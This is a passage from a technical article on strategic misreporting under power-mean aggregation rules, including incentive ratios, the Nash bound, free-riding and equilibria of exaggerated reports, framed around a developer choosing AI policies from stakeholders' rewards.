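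These cut-offs apply to contests between policies that are both above them, so they don't protect the liar from ending up with their worst policy. Suppose the stakeholder with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 faces two others, who report 0, 0.7 and 1, and 0, 0.8 and 1. At p = 1 the honest totals are 1, 2.1 and 2, so the developer picks the second policy, the compromise. If the stakeholder reports 0.36 instead of 0.6, the compromise's total falls to 1.86 and the developer picks the third policy, which gives the liar 0. At p = 0 the compromise wins with or without the lie, because the first and third policies each give someone zero, which makes their products zero.

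By the same reasoning, every lie about the middle carries some risk under range normalization when p is positive. Range normalization forces the liar to report both ends truthfully, so h is zero at the top and, for positive p, at the bottom too. If h never falls between those ends, it must be zero throughout, which means the report is honest. When p is 0 or below, the term for a reward of zero is minus infinity, so the developer never picks the liar's worst policy if any policy gives everyone more than zero, and understating compromises becomes safe.

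A developer who uses p ≤ 0 can restore the risk that a liar gets their own worst policy by normalizing rewards to a range such as 0.01 to 1. This also handles the case in which every policy is somebody's worst. But with a floor that low, the developer would seldom choose the liar's worst policy, so the deterrent is weak.

A risky lie can still help on average, or become safe for someone who knows a little about the others. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) analyses a related rule for allocating three or more goods, which scales each person's values to the same total and gives each good to whoever values it most. A person who knows nothing about the others' reports has no safe lie, because moving value from one good to another may lose them the first when they would have won the second anyway. Knowing one rival's report can make a lie safe. For example, if that rival outbids them on every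 good but one, they lose nothing by placing their whole total on the remaining good, and they may win it.

Economists have studied the same lie in bargaining, where a bargainer reports a less concave utility function than their true one. A function is concave if each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before, and a less concave one makes compromises look less attractive compared with getting everything. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) reviews results showing that this lie benefits the liar under both the Nash rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each bargainer the same fraction of the most they could have obtained, so it corresponds to maximin after range normalization. Under the Nash rule, if everyone's preferences over the goods are public and only the curvature is private, a bargainer's best strategy is to report the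 least concave function allowed, whatever the others do.

The division problem shows how the gain varies with the exponent. Two stakeholders divide one unit, and each one's true reward is the square root of their share. One reports their share instead, which is the true reward squared. Both the true and reported rewards run from 0 to 1, so range normalization leaves them unchanged.

| Exponent p | Liar's share (0.5 if honest) |
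|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.667 |
| −1 | 0.647 |
| minus infinity (maximin) | 0.618 |

The liar gains from the lie at every exponent, and here gains least under maximin, the rule most vulnerable to understatement when reports are not normalized. The risk at positive exponents doesn't appear here because the liar's true reward is always well above the cut-off.

### What each exponent can ignore

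Social choice theorists reach similar results by asking which comparisons between people's utilities are meaningful and requiring a rule to use only those. The table below gives Berdoz and Wattenhofer's list for exponents up to 1 and adds the row missing from it, for a shared zero and private units. The results also assume conditions such as equal treatment of everyone and respect for unanimous preferences.

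| What people's rewards have in common | Changes the rule must ignore | Exponents that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and a meaningful zero | Everyone multiplies by the same factor | Any |
| Unit and an arbitrary zero | Everyone applies the same factor and the same shift | 1 and minus infinity |
| Levels only | Everyone applies the same increasing function | Minus infinity |
| Unit only | Each person shifts by their own constant | 1 |
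| Zero only (added) | Each person multiplies by their own factor | 0 |
| Nothing, but each person's gaps are meaningful | Each person applies their own factor and shift | None |
| Nothing, and only rankings are meaningful | Each person applies their own increasing function | None |

The top row describes what philosophers call an interpersonal ratio scale. Nebel explains that if one person's number on this scale is twice another's, that person is twice as well off. Nebel considers it the strongest scale on which anyone could plausibly measure welfare, but notes that it still severely restricts the rules one can use.

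Only the table rows in which each person makes their own change describe protection against an individual misreport. Those rows match the results derived above, where p = 1 protects against shifting, p = 0 protects against rescaling, and no exponent protects against someone who can do both. In the rows where everyone applies the same change, a rule only has to be unaffected by changes that all stakeholders make together, which no single liar can bring about. For example, the maximin rule qualifies in the row for levels because a common change leaves the worst-off person worst off, but one person can still manipulate it by understating their rewards.

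### Why no rule can ignore every unit and every zero

The "none" in the table applies to more than power means. Berdoz and Wattenhofer attribute it to Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining individual preferences into one ranking.

Suppose a rule ranks policies by two stakeholders' rewards, and the ranking doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of either stakeholder's rewards. Suppose also that the first stakeholder prefers policy x to policy y, the second prefers y to x, and they disagree in the same direction about another pair. For each stakeholder, some factor and shift turn their rewards for the original pair into their rewards for the new pair, because two values are enough to determine both. These changes don't affect the ranking, so the rule must resolve both disagreements the same way.

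Such disagreements also cannot all be ties. If they were, x would tie with y, and so would a policy slightly better than x for both stakeholders, as long as the second stakeholder still preferred y. That policy would then tie with x, even though both stakeholders prefer it. So whenever the two disagree in this direction, the same person wins, however little they gain and however much the other loses, which is impossible under a rule that treats them equally.

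Range normalization ignores every unit and every zero without contradicting this argument, because the argument assumes that the ranking of two policies depends only on the rewards from those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. After range normalization, the ranking also depends on each stakeholder's best and worst policies. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, observe that giving up this condition lets a voting procedure generate comparisons between people as a by-product. They doubt that the resulting ranking is an adequate guide to what is better for society.

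Economists have nonetheless developed such rules in detail. Relative utilitarianism applies the utilitarian rule after range normalization. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives it from axioms and credits Sprumont with doing the same for its egalitarian counterpart in 2013. The normalization gives everyone the same distance between best and worst, even someone with little at stake. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) traces this choice to the wish to treat people anonymously, and acknowledges that choosing any other ranges or weights would be a hard ethical problem.

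Dropping independence also lets stakeholders gain by misreporting their rewards for policies that nobody would choose. Suppose stakeholder 1's true rewards for policies K, L and M are 20, 16 and 10, which normalize to 1, 0.6 and 0. Stakeholder 2's normalized rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. At p = 1 the totals are 1, 1.1 and 1, and the developer picks L. Then someone proposes a policy N, which stakeholder 1 rates at 0 and stakeholder 2 at the middle of their range. Stakeholder 1's normalized rewards become 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, the totals become 1, 1.3, 1.5 and 0.5, and the developer picks M. Adding N has lowered stakeholder 1's true reward from 16 to 10. Stakeholder 1 can reverse this by reporting that N is no worse than M. The reported range then runs from 10 to 20 again, and the developer picks L.

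Zhong and colleagues mention that Nash's original bargaining solution also removes both the unit and the zero. It counts only each party's gains over what they would get without an agreement, so a party who adds a constant to all their rewards, including that reference level, changes nothing. This protection fails if a party can misstate the reference level alone. A party who overstates what they would get without an agreement subtracts a constant from all their gains, and at p = 0 that lie never hurts them.

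## How much one stakeholder can gain: theorems and simulated votes

### The incentive ratio

A lie that never hurts the liar may still gain them very little, so a developer comparing exponents also needs to know how large the gains can be. Computer scientists measure this with the incentive ratio. In each case, they divide a stakeholder's true reward from the best lie by the true reward from honesty, holding everyone else's reports fixed. A rule's incentive ratio is the highest value this fraction can reach or approach over all cases. A ratio of 1 means the rule is strategyproof, and a ratio of 2 means lying can at most double a stakeholder's reward. If honesty brings nothing and a lie brings something, the ratio is infinite.

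The measure requires a reward scale with a meaningful zero. Raising a true reward from 0.5 to 1 doubles it, but if all the true rewards were 10 higher, the same change would raise it by about 5%.

Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, work out the ratio for voters who divide a budget among projects. Each voter approves some of the projects, and their utility is the share of the budget that goes to those projects. A project can also stand for a policy, and its budget share for the probability that the developer uses that policy. Every approval counts as 1, so voters can't inflate or shrink their scale and can lie only by adding or removing approvals.

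In this setting, the ratio is 1 for the utilitarian rule and 2 for the Nash rule. For the egalitarian rule with m projects, the ratio is at most m and, for suitable m, at least (m − 2)/2, so it grows in proportion to the number of projects.

The utilitarian rule gives the whole budget to the most-approved projects, so a voter can do no better than approve exactly the projects they like. But some voters get nothing. Aziz and colleagues start from a 2021 theorem by Brandl and three co-authors, which shows that no strategyproof rule can both avoid waste and guarantee every voter something. They ask how much strategyproofness a developer has to give up to get the other two properties.

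### The same lie at five exponents

An example from Aziz and colleagues has seven voters and three projects. Two voters approve only project a, three approve a and b, one approves b and c, and one approves only c. The sixth voter, who likes b and c, claims to like only b. Aziz and colleagues work out the egalitarian case, and the other rows follow from the same calculation.

| Exponent p | Sixth voter's utility if honest | After dropping c | Gain |
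|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.228 | 1.14 times |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.429 | 1.29 times |
| −1 | 0.414 | 0.562 | 1.36 times |
| minus infinity (egalitarian) | 0.500 | 0.667 | 1.33 times |

This lie is called free-riding. The seventh voter likes only c, so at every exponent below 1, c keeps some funding without the sixth voter's support. By dropping c, the sixth voter appears worse off than they are, and an inequality-averse rule compensates them by spending more on b. Reporting every reward lower also works by reducing the voter's apparent utility, but a free-rider does this by hiding their approval of a project that others' support will keep funded.

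The utilitarian rule doesn't compensate voters in this way, because its outcome doesn't depend on how well off they already are. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (2023) proves a similar result for groups that vote on several issues. Under the utilitarian rule, the vote on one issue doesn't affect the others, so free-riding achieves nothing. The paper also covers two broad families of rules, one that gives each further win a voter gets its own weight and one that weights voters by how satisfied they are compared with others. Voters can manipulate every rule in both families by free-riding, except the utilitarian rule.

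### How large the gain can get under the egalitarian rule

Under the egalitarian rule, lying can multiply a voter's utility by at most m. Splitting the budget evenly among the m projects gives every voter at least 1/m, since everyone approves at least one project. The rule maximizes the lowest utility, so a truthful voter already gets at least 1/m, and lying cannot raise that utility above 1.

For the lower bound, Aziz and colleagues construct a family of cases in which the gain grows with the number of projects. The smallest has nine voters and eight projects. Three of the projects each serve a different group of three voters. If all voters are honest, the egalitarian rule gives each of these three projects a third of the budget. One voter likes one of these three projects and all five others, so that voter gets 1/3.

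Suppose this voter claims to like only one of the five. The old division would then give them a reported utility of zero. Maximizing the lowest reported utility now requires spending the whole budget on those five projects, which gives every voter a reported utility of 2/7. The liar truly likes all five, so their utility rises from 1/3 to 1. In the larger versions, with 2k + 2 projects and k² voters, the same lie multiplies the liar's utility by k.

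Gains of nearly this size also occur at finite exponents. In each of these cases, the division that maximizes the lowest utility is unique both before and after the lie, and the power mean's choice approaches it as p falls. With a sufficiently negative exponent, the lying voter in the nine-voter case can therefore almost triple their utility, which is more than anyone can gain under the Nash rule.

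### Why an exponent just below 1 is not nearly strategyproof

Aziz and colleagues prove that every rule that maximizes a sum of strictly concave functions of the voters' utilities has a ratio of at least 2. This covers the power mean at every finite p below 1. The ratio is 2 at p = 0 and still at least 2 at p = 0.99, but it drops to 1 at p = 1.

The smallest useful version of their proof has six voters and five projects, here called P, Q, R, S and T.

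| Voter | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | P, S, T |
| 2 | P, R, T |
| 3 | P, R, S |
| 4 (the liar) | Q, R, S, T |
| 5 and 6 | Q |

Each project has exactly three approvals, so the six utilities add up to 3 no matter how the developer divides the budget, and the utilitarian rule ranks all divisions equally. Any exponent below 1, however close, breaks this tie in favour of equality. The most equal outcome gives every voter, including voter 4, a utility of 1/2, and the only way to achieve it is to give half the budget to P and half to Q.

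If voter 4 drops Q, the other four projects become interchangeable, because each of the first four voters now approves all but one of them. The rule splits the money it doesn't spend on Q evenly among these four projects. Three quarters of that money goes to projects voter 4 approves, and voter 4 also benefits from everything spent on Q.

| Exponent p | Voter 4's utility if honest | After dropping Q | Ratio |
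|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ties split evenly | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.813 | 1.63 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.833 | 1.67 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.845 | 1.69 |
| minus infinity (egalitarian) | 0.5 | 0.857 | 1.71 |

Larger versions of the example bring the ratio closer to 2. With 100 voters and 52 projects, it is at least 1.96 at every exponent below 1.

The table also shows that the jump at p = 1 comes from the honest outcome. Honest reports produce a tie under the utilitarian rule (p = 1), whereas p = 0.99 gives equality. After the lie, both exponents give voter 4 the same utility to two decimal places. As p approaches 1, the power mean approaches a utilitarian rule that breaks ties in favour of equality, and voters can exploit this tie-breaking.

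Exact ties are rare, however, so we can infer little from the result about typical votes at p = 0.99. If one project leads every other by at least three approvals, no single ballot can remove that lead. An exponent close enough to 1 then gives that project nearly the whole budget, whatever one voter reports. A developer who picks p = 0.99 may therefore see little profitable lying, but has no guarantee against it.

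Aziz and colleagues give an exact ratio for the Nash rule but not for other finite exponents below 1. Their lower bound still shows that none of these exponents has a lower worst case than the Nash rule.

They also prove that 2 is the lowest possible ratio in two other classes of rules, both of which include the Nash rule. Rules in the first class guarantee any group of voters who share an approved project an average utility of at least the group's share of the electorate. Rules in the second class avoid waste, satisfy a milder fairness condition and meet some basic requirements, such as ignoring voters' names.

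A developer can bring the ratio below 2 by spending part of the budget regardless of the votes. With m projects, for example, the developer could divide 1/(m + 1) of the budget by the Nash rule and split the rest evenly. Aziz and colleagues put the ratio for this mixture between 1.2 and 1.33. But with ten projects, the votes would decide how to spend only one eleventh of the budget, and the mixture would lose most of the benefits of the Nash rule.

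### Why lying can at most double a reward under the Nash rule

The proof of the upper bound uses two facts. The first is that if the developer moves from the Nash outcome to any other division of the budget, the n voters' ratios of new to old utility add up to at most n. If they added up to more, the percentage changes in utility would add up to more than zero, and a small step toward the new division would raise the product of utilities, which the Nash outcome already maximizes.

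The second fact limits how much one voter can reduce the others' utilities. Suppose a voter leaves and the developer recalculates the Nash outcome for those who remain. The leaver loses at most 100% of their utility, so by the first fact the others' percentage gains add up to at most 100%. The product of the others' utilities grows most when their percentage gains are equal, by a factor of at most (1 + 1/(n − 1))^(n−1), which is always below e, about 2.72. A voter's presence can therefore divide that product by at most e, whether the voter is honest or lying.

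Now suppose a lie more than doubles the liar's utility. By the second fact, the product of the others' utilities after the lie is at least 1/e times the highest product they could have without the liar, and so at least 1/e times their product when everyone was honest. If we divide each other person's utility after the lie by their utility when everyone was honest, the resulting n − 1 ratios have a product of at least 1/e, so their sum is more than n − 2. Adding the liar's own ratio, which is above 2, brings the total above n, which contradicts the first fact.

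Roughly, the percentages of utility that the others lose to a liar add up to no more than 100%, the equivalent of one person's whole utility. The same method shows that if several voters coordinate their lies under the Nash rule, they can't all more than double their utilities.

The proof doesn't depend on voters submitting approvals, so the bound also holds when people report numbers on any scale. It requires only that each report is non-negative and concave over the possible divisions of the budget. Reports are automatically concave if the developer asks for a reward for each policy and calculates the expected reward of every mixture. The bound then limits the gain from all the misreports described earlier, including shifting, as long as no reported reward falls below zero.

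The bound requires that the developer can randomize between policies. Suppose the first policy gives two stakeholders rewards of 1 and 1, and the second gives them 100 and 0.005. If the developer has to pick one, the Nash rule picks the first policy, because the product of its rewards is 1 and the second's is 0.5. But if the first stakeholder reports a reward of 0.001 for the first policy, the rule picks the second, and their true reward rises from 1 to 100. If the developer can randomize, honest reports already lead to a nearly even lottery between the policies. This gives the first stakeholder an expected reward of just over 50, which lying can't double because the most they can get is 100.

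### What free scales do to the other exponents

The utilitarian rule's ratio of 1 depends on voters having no scale to exaggerate. Suppose n people each want a different project, and each person's true reward is their project's share of the budget. Honest reports give everyone 1/n at every exponent (at p = 1 this requires splitting ties evenly). If one person multiplies their reports by c, the division formula for two stakeholders extends to

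liar's share = c^(p/(1−p)) / (c^(p/(1−p)) + n − 1).

At any nonzero exponent below 1, the liar can make the power of c as large as they like by rescaling far enough in the profitable direction. Their share of the budget then approaches 1, which is n times what they would get by reporting honestly. They can gain as much at p = 1, where any exaggeration wins the whole budget, and under maximin, where their share approaches 1 as they shrink their reported rewards toward zero.

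For ten people, the table shows how much the liar must change the scale to take half the budget, and how much the liar gains if the developer limits rescaling to a factor of 10 in either direction.

| Exponent p | Scale change needed for half the budget | Gain with a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any inflation wins everything | 10 times |
| 0.9 | Multiply by 1.28 | Nearly 10 times |
| 0.5 | Multiply by 9 | 5.3 times |
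| 0.1 | Multiply by about 387 million | 1.25 times |
| 0 | Nothing works | None |
| −1 | Divide by 81 | 2.6 times |
| −5 | Divide by about 14 | 4.3 times |
| minus infinity (maximin) | Divide by 9 | 5.3 times |

Without a limit on how much people can misreport their scale, the Nash rule is therefore the only rule in the family whose incentive ratio stays bounded as the number of people grows. With a limit, exponents near 0 are also fairly safe in this example. The worst-case ratio doesn't show this because it allows misreports of any size, including one by a factor of 387 million.

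The Nash rule loses its bound of 2 if people can report reward functions that aren't concave. In the same example, a person whose true reward is their share x could report the convex function xᵏ, which range normalization leaves unchanged. At p = 0 this multiplies their weight by k, so their share becomes k/(k + n − 1). With ten people, reporting x³ raises the person's share from 10% to 25%. With a large k they get almost everything, which is again a gain of about a factor of n. To keep the bound, a developer has to collect rewards for individual policies and do the averaging, or reject reports in which extra budget is worth more to a person the more they already have.

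### Simulated votes

A worst case may need an unlikely combination of ballots, so Aziz and colleagues also simulated votes. They used ten projects and between 10 and 100 voters, and generated ballots in three ways. In the random model, each voter approves each project with 30% probability. In the spatial model, voters and projects are random points in a ball, and voters approve the projects near them. In the ranking model, voters' preferences vary randomly around a common ranking, and each voter approves a random number of projects from the top of their own list.

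The simulations generated 1,000 sets of ballots for each model and number of voters. In each set, they tested every possible false ballot for every voter and recorded the largest gain. The results for 100 voters were as follows.

| Model | Nash: average gain | Nash: largest gain | Egalitarian: average gain | Egalitarian: largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.12 times | 1.32 times | 1.74 times | 2.80 times |
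| Spatial | 1.18 times | 1.60 times | 1.74 times | 2.57 times |
| Ranking | 1.11 times | 1.46 times | 1.73 times | 2.40 times |

At least one voter could gain by lying in 100% of ballot sets under the Nash rule and in 97% to 100% under the egalitarian rule. Counting manipulable votes would therefore make the two rules look equally bad, although they differ in how much a liar gains. The average gains overstate what an ordinary voter could expect, because they describe the voter with the most to gain in each set, who knows everyone else's ballot and picks the best of about a thousand possible lies.

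Having more voters didn't make the egalitarian rule safer within this range. With ten voters, the average gain from lying was between 1.50 and 1.64, lower than with 100. Aziz and colleagues expect the problem to disappear in very large electorates. Once every project has a voter who approves nothing else, the egalitarian rule has to split the budget evenly, and no single lie helps much.

They attribute the egalitarian rule's results to free-riding. In almost every set of ballots, some voter could gain a lot by approving only the favourite projects that had received no money. Under this rule, one ballot indicating very low satisfaction is enough to redirect funds, however many people voted differently. The Nash rule also responds to such a ballot, but weighs it against everyone else's losses.

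Worst-case ratios don't always predict simulated gains this well. Aziz and colleagues also tested the fair utilitarian rule, which is outside the power-mean family and has a worst-case ratio that grows with the number of voters. With 100 voters, the average gain under this rule was only 1.10 to 1.17, about the same as under the Nash rule. The only power means they simulated were the Nash and egalitarian rules, so the typical gain at p = 0.5 or p = −5 remains unknown.

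### Private goods and the cost of truthfulness

The Nash rule has the same ratio when each person gets their own part of a resource as when everyone shares the benefit of a public project or a single AI policy. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) proves this for cake cutting, the standard model for dividing a resource whose parts people value differently. Someone who misreports both how much they value each part and where the parts begin and end still can't more than double their reward.

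Their example of a nearly doubled reward is also a form of free-riding. Suppose ten people divide a cake with three parts. Person 1 values the parts at 10, 9 and 0, and the other nine people value them at 0, 1 and 9. If everyone is honest, person 1 gets the first part, worth 10, and the others share the rest. If person 1 claims to value the first part at almost nothing and the other two as everyone else does, they still get the first part, because nobody else wants it. But they now appear to have received almost nothing, so the Nash rule gives them nearly all of the second part as well, and their true reward rises from 10 to almost 19. With n people, the same lie multiplies the reward by nearly 2 − 1/n.

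Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, show that a developer can remove the incentive to lie by discarding some of the resource. Their Partial Allocation mechanism first calculates the Nash division. For each person, it then compares the product of the others' rewards with what that product would have been without that person. If the person's presence cuts the product to 60% of that value, they receive 60% of their Nash share, and the mechanism discards the rest.

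The person then does best by reporting truthfully. Their final reward is the product of everyone's rewards under the Nash rule, divided by a number that their report can't affect. The Nash rule maximizes this product when the report is true, so a lie can't increase it.

If ten people want the same good equally, each person's presence cuts the product of the others' rewards to 0.9⁹, or 39%, of what it would be without that person, so the mechanism discards 61% of the good. Cole and colleagues prove that everyone keeps at least 1/e, or about 37%, of their Nash reward. They also prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee everyone more than half of that reward.

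The truthfulness result applies to a fixed list of items, each uniform in quality. In cake cutting, a person can mislead the mechanism into discarding a part worthless to them by merging it with a part they like. Bei and colleagues show that the incentive ratio of Partial Allocation then lies between 1.44 and 2.72, so its worst case may exceed that of the plain Nash rule. Choosing the discarded portion at random makes honest reporting the best strategy again, on average.

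They also describe mechanisms between the two extremes, which discard less and allow some gain from lying. One of them limits the gain to a factor of 1.41 and guarantees everyone 61% of their Nash reward. For a fixed list of items, no deterministic mechanism with that limit on the gain can guarantee more than 71%.

It is hard to see how a developer could use Partial Allocation when everyone shares one AI policy, because the mechanism has to reduce one person's reward without changing anyone else's. The developer could deliberately give certain users a worse service, but those users would have done nothing wrong.

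### Lies that need no knowledge of others

The incentive ratio assumes that the liar knows what everyone else reports. Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, study obvious manipulations, which a liar can identify without knowing the other reports. A lie is an obvious manipulation if it improves the worst or the best outcome the liar could face, over all possible reports by the others. They study indivisible items that each go to one person, and for the utilitarian and egalitarian rules they require each person's values to add up to 1.

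By this criterion, the utilitarian rule does better than the Nash rule. With three or more people and a suitable way of breaking ties, the utilitarian rule has no obvious manipulations, though it has them with only two people. The Nash and egalitarian rules have obvious manipulations for any number of people.

Under the Nash rule, a person can improve their worst possible outcome by lying, even without knowing what the others report. In one case with three people and four items, person 1 truly values the items at 3.9, 3, 2 and 0.9. If person 1 is honest, the worst possible outcome is to get only the third item, worth 2. This happens, for example, if person 2 wants only the second item and person 3 values the first item at 2, the fourth at 1 and the others at 0. If person 1 instead reports 2, 2, 1 and 1, person 1 always gets either one of their two favourite items or at least two items. Their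 worst outcome is then worth at least 2.9, which is 45% more than if they were honest.

The utilitarian rule passes the test largely because it guarantees nobody a minimum. With three or more people, anyone, honest or lying, may be outbid on every item and get nothing, so no lie improves the worst outcome. Lying can still bring large gains. Suppose person 1 values two items at 0.5 each, while one rival values them at 0.6 and 0.4 and another at 0.4 and 0.6. Person 1 gets nothing by reporting honestly, but wins the first item by placing their whole total on it. The incentive ratio is therefore infinite, even though the lie isn't obvious.

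Psomas and Verma also note that if values don't have to add up to 1, the utilitarian rule has no obvious manipulations for any number of people. Anyone can then win every item by inflating their values enough, but this lie doesn't count as obvious because rivals could always inflate more. A developer worried about misreported scales would therefore learn little from this test.

The Nash rule's poor result also depends on the items being indivisible. Psomas and Verma cite earlier work on cake cutting that found no obvious manipulations under any rule that avoids waste and gives each of n people at least 1/n of what they think the whole cake is worth. The Nash rule meets both conditions when it divides a cake. Its bound of 2 also holds only if the developer can divide the resource or randomize the choice. Neither guarantee applies when a developer must choose one of a few fixed policies.

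## What happens when every stakeholder misreports

The incentive ratio describes a single liar, with everyone else's reports held fixed. But if rescaling benefits one stakeholder, others usually have a reason to do it too, and each lie changes the effect of the others. Economists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of reports in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

### Reports limited to an interval

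In the division problem, a developer splits one unit between two stakeholders, and stakeholder i's reward is aᵢ times their share. Suppose the true values of a₁ and a₂ are 1 and 4, and the developer accepts any reported value from 0.1 to 10. When p is between 0 and 1, a higher report raises a stakeholder's share whatever the other one reports, so both report 10. When p is negative, both report 0.1. Either way the reports are equal and each stakeholder gets half, the same split that p = 0 produces from honest reports.

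This makes the outcome worse for the developer whenever honest reports would have led to an unequal split. The table gives the power mean of the true rewards in both cases.

| Exponent p | Honest split | Power mean if both are honest | Power mean if both misreport | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ties split evenly) | 0 and 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 10% |
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | None |
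| −1 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.889 | 0.8 | 10% |
| −5 | 0.76 and 0.24 | 0.827 | 0.574 | 31% |
| minus infinity (maximin) | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 37.5% |

The outcome in each row is scored by the power mean with that row's exponent. The losses are small near p = 0 because those rules depend little on the reported scales, even when the reports are true.

When both stakeholders misreport, the one whose true value is 1 gains at positive exponents, and the one whose true value is 4 gains at negative exponents. The other stakeholder loses, but would not do better by reporting honestly. For example, at p = 0.5, if the stakeholder whose true value is 1 reports 10 and the other truthfully reports 4, the honest stakeholder gets a share of only 0.29 and would do better by also reporting 10.

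Tighter limits don't help, because the split depends only on the ratio of the two reports, which is 1 whenever both reach the same limit. With limits of 1 and 4, only one of the two stakeholders has to lie to produce the equal split. Without limits, there is no equilibrium at a nonzero exponent, because each stakeholder always gains by misreporting a little more.

### What the developer can no longer learn

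The equal split depends on the symmetry of this example. In Moulin's radio problem, where listeners share airtime between stations, suppose one station has 15 fans and the other has 5. If everyone reports the same extreme intensity, the larger station gets 90% of the airtime at p = 0.5, 75% at p = 0 and 50% under maximin. The exponent still determines how much group size counts, but the outcome no longer depends on how strongly each fan feels.

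The same loss of information occurs whenever the developer chooses from a fixed list of policies, every reported reward must lie between two limits, and stakeholders can only rescale. A larger effective weight never lowers a stakeholder's true reward, whatever the others report. At positive p, everyone can therefore safely inflate their reported rewards until the highest reaches the upper limit. The developer then receives each person's rewards divided by that person's own maximum, which removes the original scale. At negative p, everyone shrinks their reported rewards until the lowest reaches the lower limit, which also removes the scale.

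In the opening example, group A's rewards for policies X, Y and Z were 8, 4 and 3, and group B's were 1, 5 and 7. Suppose A's true rewards are 16, 8 and 6, which gives X the highest average, 8.5. With an upper limit of 20, A reports 20, 10 and 7.5, B reports 2.9, 14.3 and 20, and the utilitarian rule picks Z, whose true average is 6.5. With A's original rewards, the reports would be the same, but Z would be the correct choice.

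### Misreported curvature under the Nash rule

The Nash rule (p = 0) avoids this problem only because it doesn't use reward scale. Stakeholders can still misreport the curvature of their rewards, as in the bargaining results that Kıbrıs reviews.

Suppose two stakeholders divide one unit and each reports that their reward is their share raised to some power k. The developer requires concave reports, so k can be at most 1. The Nash rule gives the first stakeholder a share of k₁/(k₁ + k₂), which rises with k₁ whatever the other reports. Both therefore report k = 1, the least concave function allowed, and each gets half.

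If the true powers are 0.5 and 1, honest reports give a split of one third and two thirds. When both stakeholders lie, the split becomes equal, and the geometric mean of the true rewards falls from 0.620 to 0.595, a loss of about 4%. If both true powers are 0.5, both can lie without changing the split, so neither loses anything.

Choosing p = 0 therefore changes what stakeholders lie about. If the developer also accepted convex reports, k would have no upper limit, so misreports of it could escalate indefinitely, as misreports of scale can at other exponents.

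### Exaggeration when a developer averages positions

Economists have studied mutual exaggeration most closely in a simpler setting, where people report a position on a line and a central body takes the average. Averaging is the utilitarian rule if everyone's reward falls with the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal, because the mean of the ideals then gives the highest total reward.

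*Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) models players who each have one piece of private information and a publicly known bias. Each player wants the outcome to match the average of everyone's true information, shifted up or down by their own bias. In a game with ten players, a player who wants to raise the outcome by 1 has to raise their own report by 10, so exaggeration grows with the number of players.

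Opposing biases add a second motive to misreport, which Rausser and colleagues call counter-exaggeration. Suppose one of two players wants the outcome to be 1 above the true average and the other wants it to be 1 below. The first adjusts their report to bring the expected outcome to 1 above, and the second responds by adjusting theirs to bring it to 1 below. No pair of reports satisfies both players, so the escalation stops only when one of them reaches a limit on reports. In the unique equilibrium, every player except at most one reports at a limit some of the time, and a report at the limit doesn't reveal the player's exact information.

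Rausser and colleagues find that narrowing the range of permitted reports doesn't improve welfare in a class of cases that includes two mirror-image factions. Once the range covers all possible true values, widening it further has no effect, and making it narrower than the range of true values lowers welfare.

Misreporting gets worse as the number of stakeholders grows. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2008), in *Rational Exaggeration in Information Aggregation Games*, show that almost everyone in a sufficiently large group reports the most extreme value permitted, regardless of their private information. In the limit, the average report contains none of that information. By contrast, in many models of majority voting, a growing group's decision approaches the one its members would make if they pooled everything they knew.

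The damage is more limited when people report their own preferences instead of facts about the world. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, study a rule that averages the votes of people who each have an ideal point between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, everyone whose ideal is above the outcome votes 1 and everyone whose ideal is below it votes 0. In a large population, the outcome y therefore equals the share of people whose ideals are above y.

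Renault and Trannoy use this condition to bound how far lying can move the result. If the true average is m, the equilibrium outcome lies between 1 − √(1 − m) and √m. For m = 0.5, the outcome is between 0.29 and 0.71, so the distortion is at most 0.21. A population in which 71% of people want 0.71 and the rest want 0 comes close to this maximum. The true average is about 0.5, but everyone in the majority votes 1 and the outcome is 0.71. The bounds allow a larger distortion of 0.25 when m is 0.25 or 0.75, although Renault and Trannoy describe 0.21 as the largest overall. For example, if half of the people want 0.5 and the other half want 0, the true average is 0.25 and the outcome is 0.5.

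The outcome still reflects people's ideals, though less precisely than the mean of honest reports would. With equally weighted voters, the equilibrium outcome is the median of the n true ideals and the fractions 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n combined. Suppose five people have ideals of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Adding 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to these ideals gives a list with a median of 0.4, close to the honest mean of 0.38.

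Moulin proved that medians of this type are strategyproof. A developer could therefore ask stakeholders for their ideals, compute this median directly and reach the same outcome without anyone having to lie.

The ordinary median of the ideals is also strategyproof, because a person whose ideal is above the median cannot raise it by reporting an even higher ideal. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a median for reward models for a related reason. The utilitarian rule also selects the median if rewards fall in proportion to distance instead of squared distance. Whether lying benefits a person under a utilitarian rule can therefore depend on the reward function that the developer assumes.

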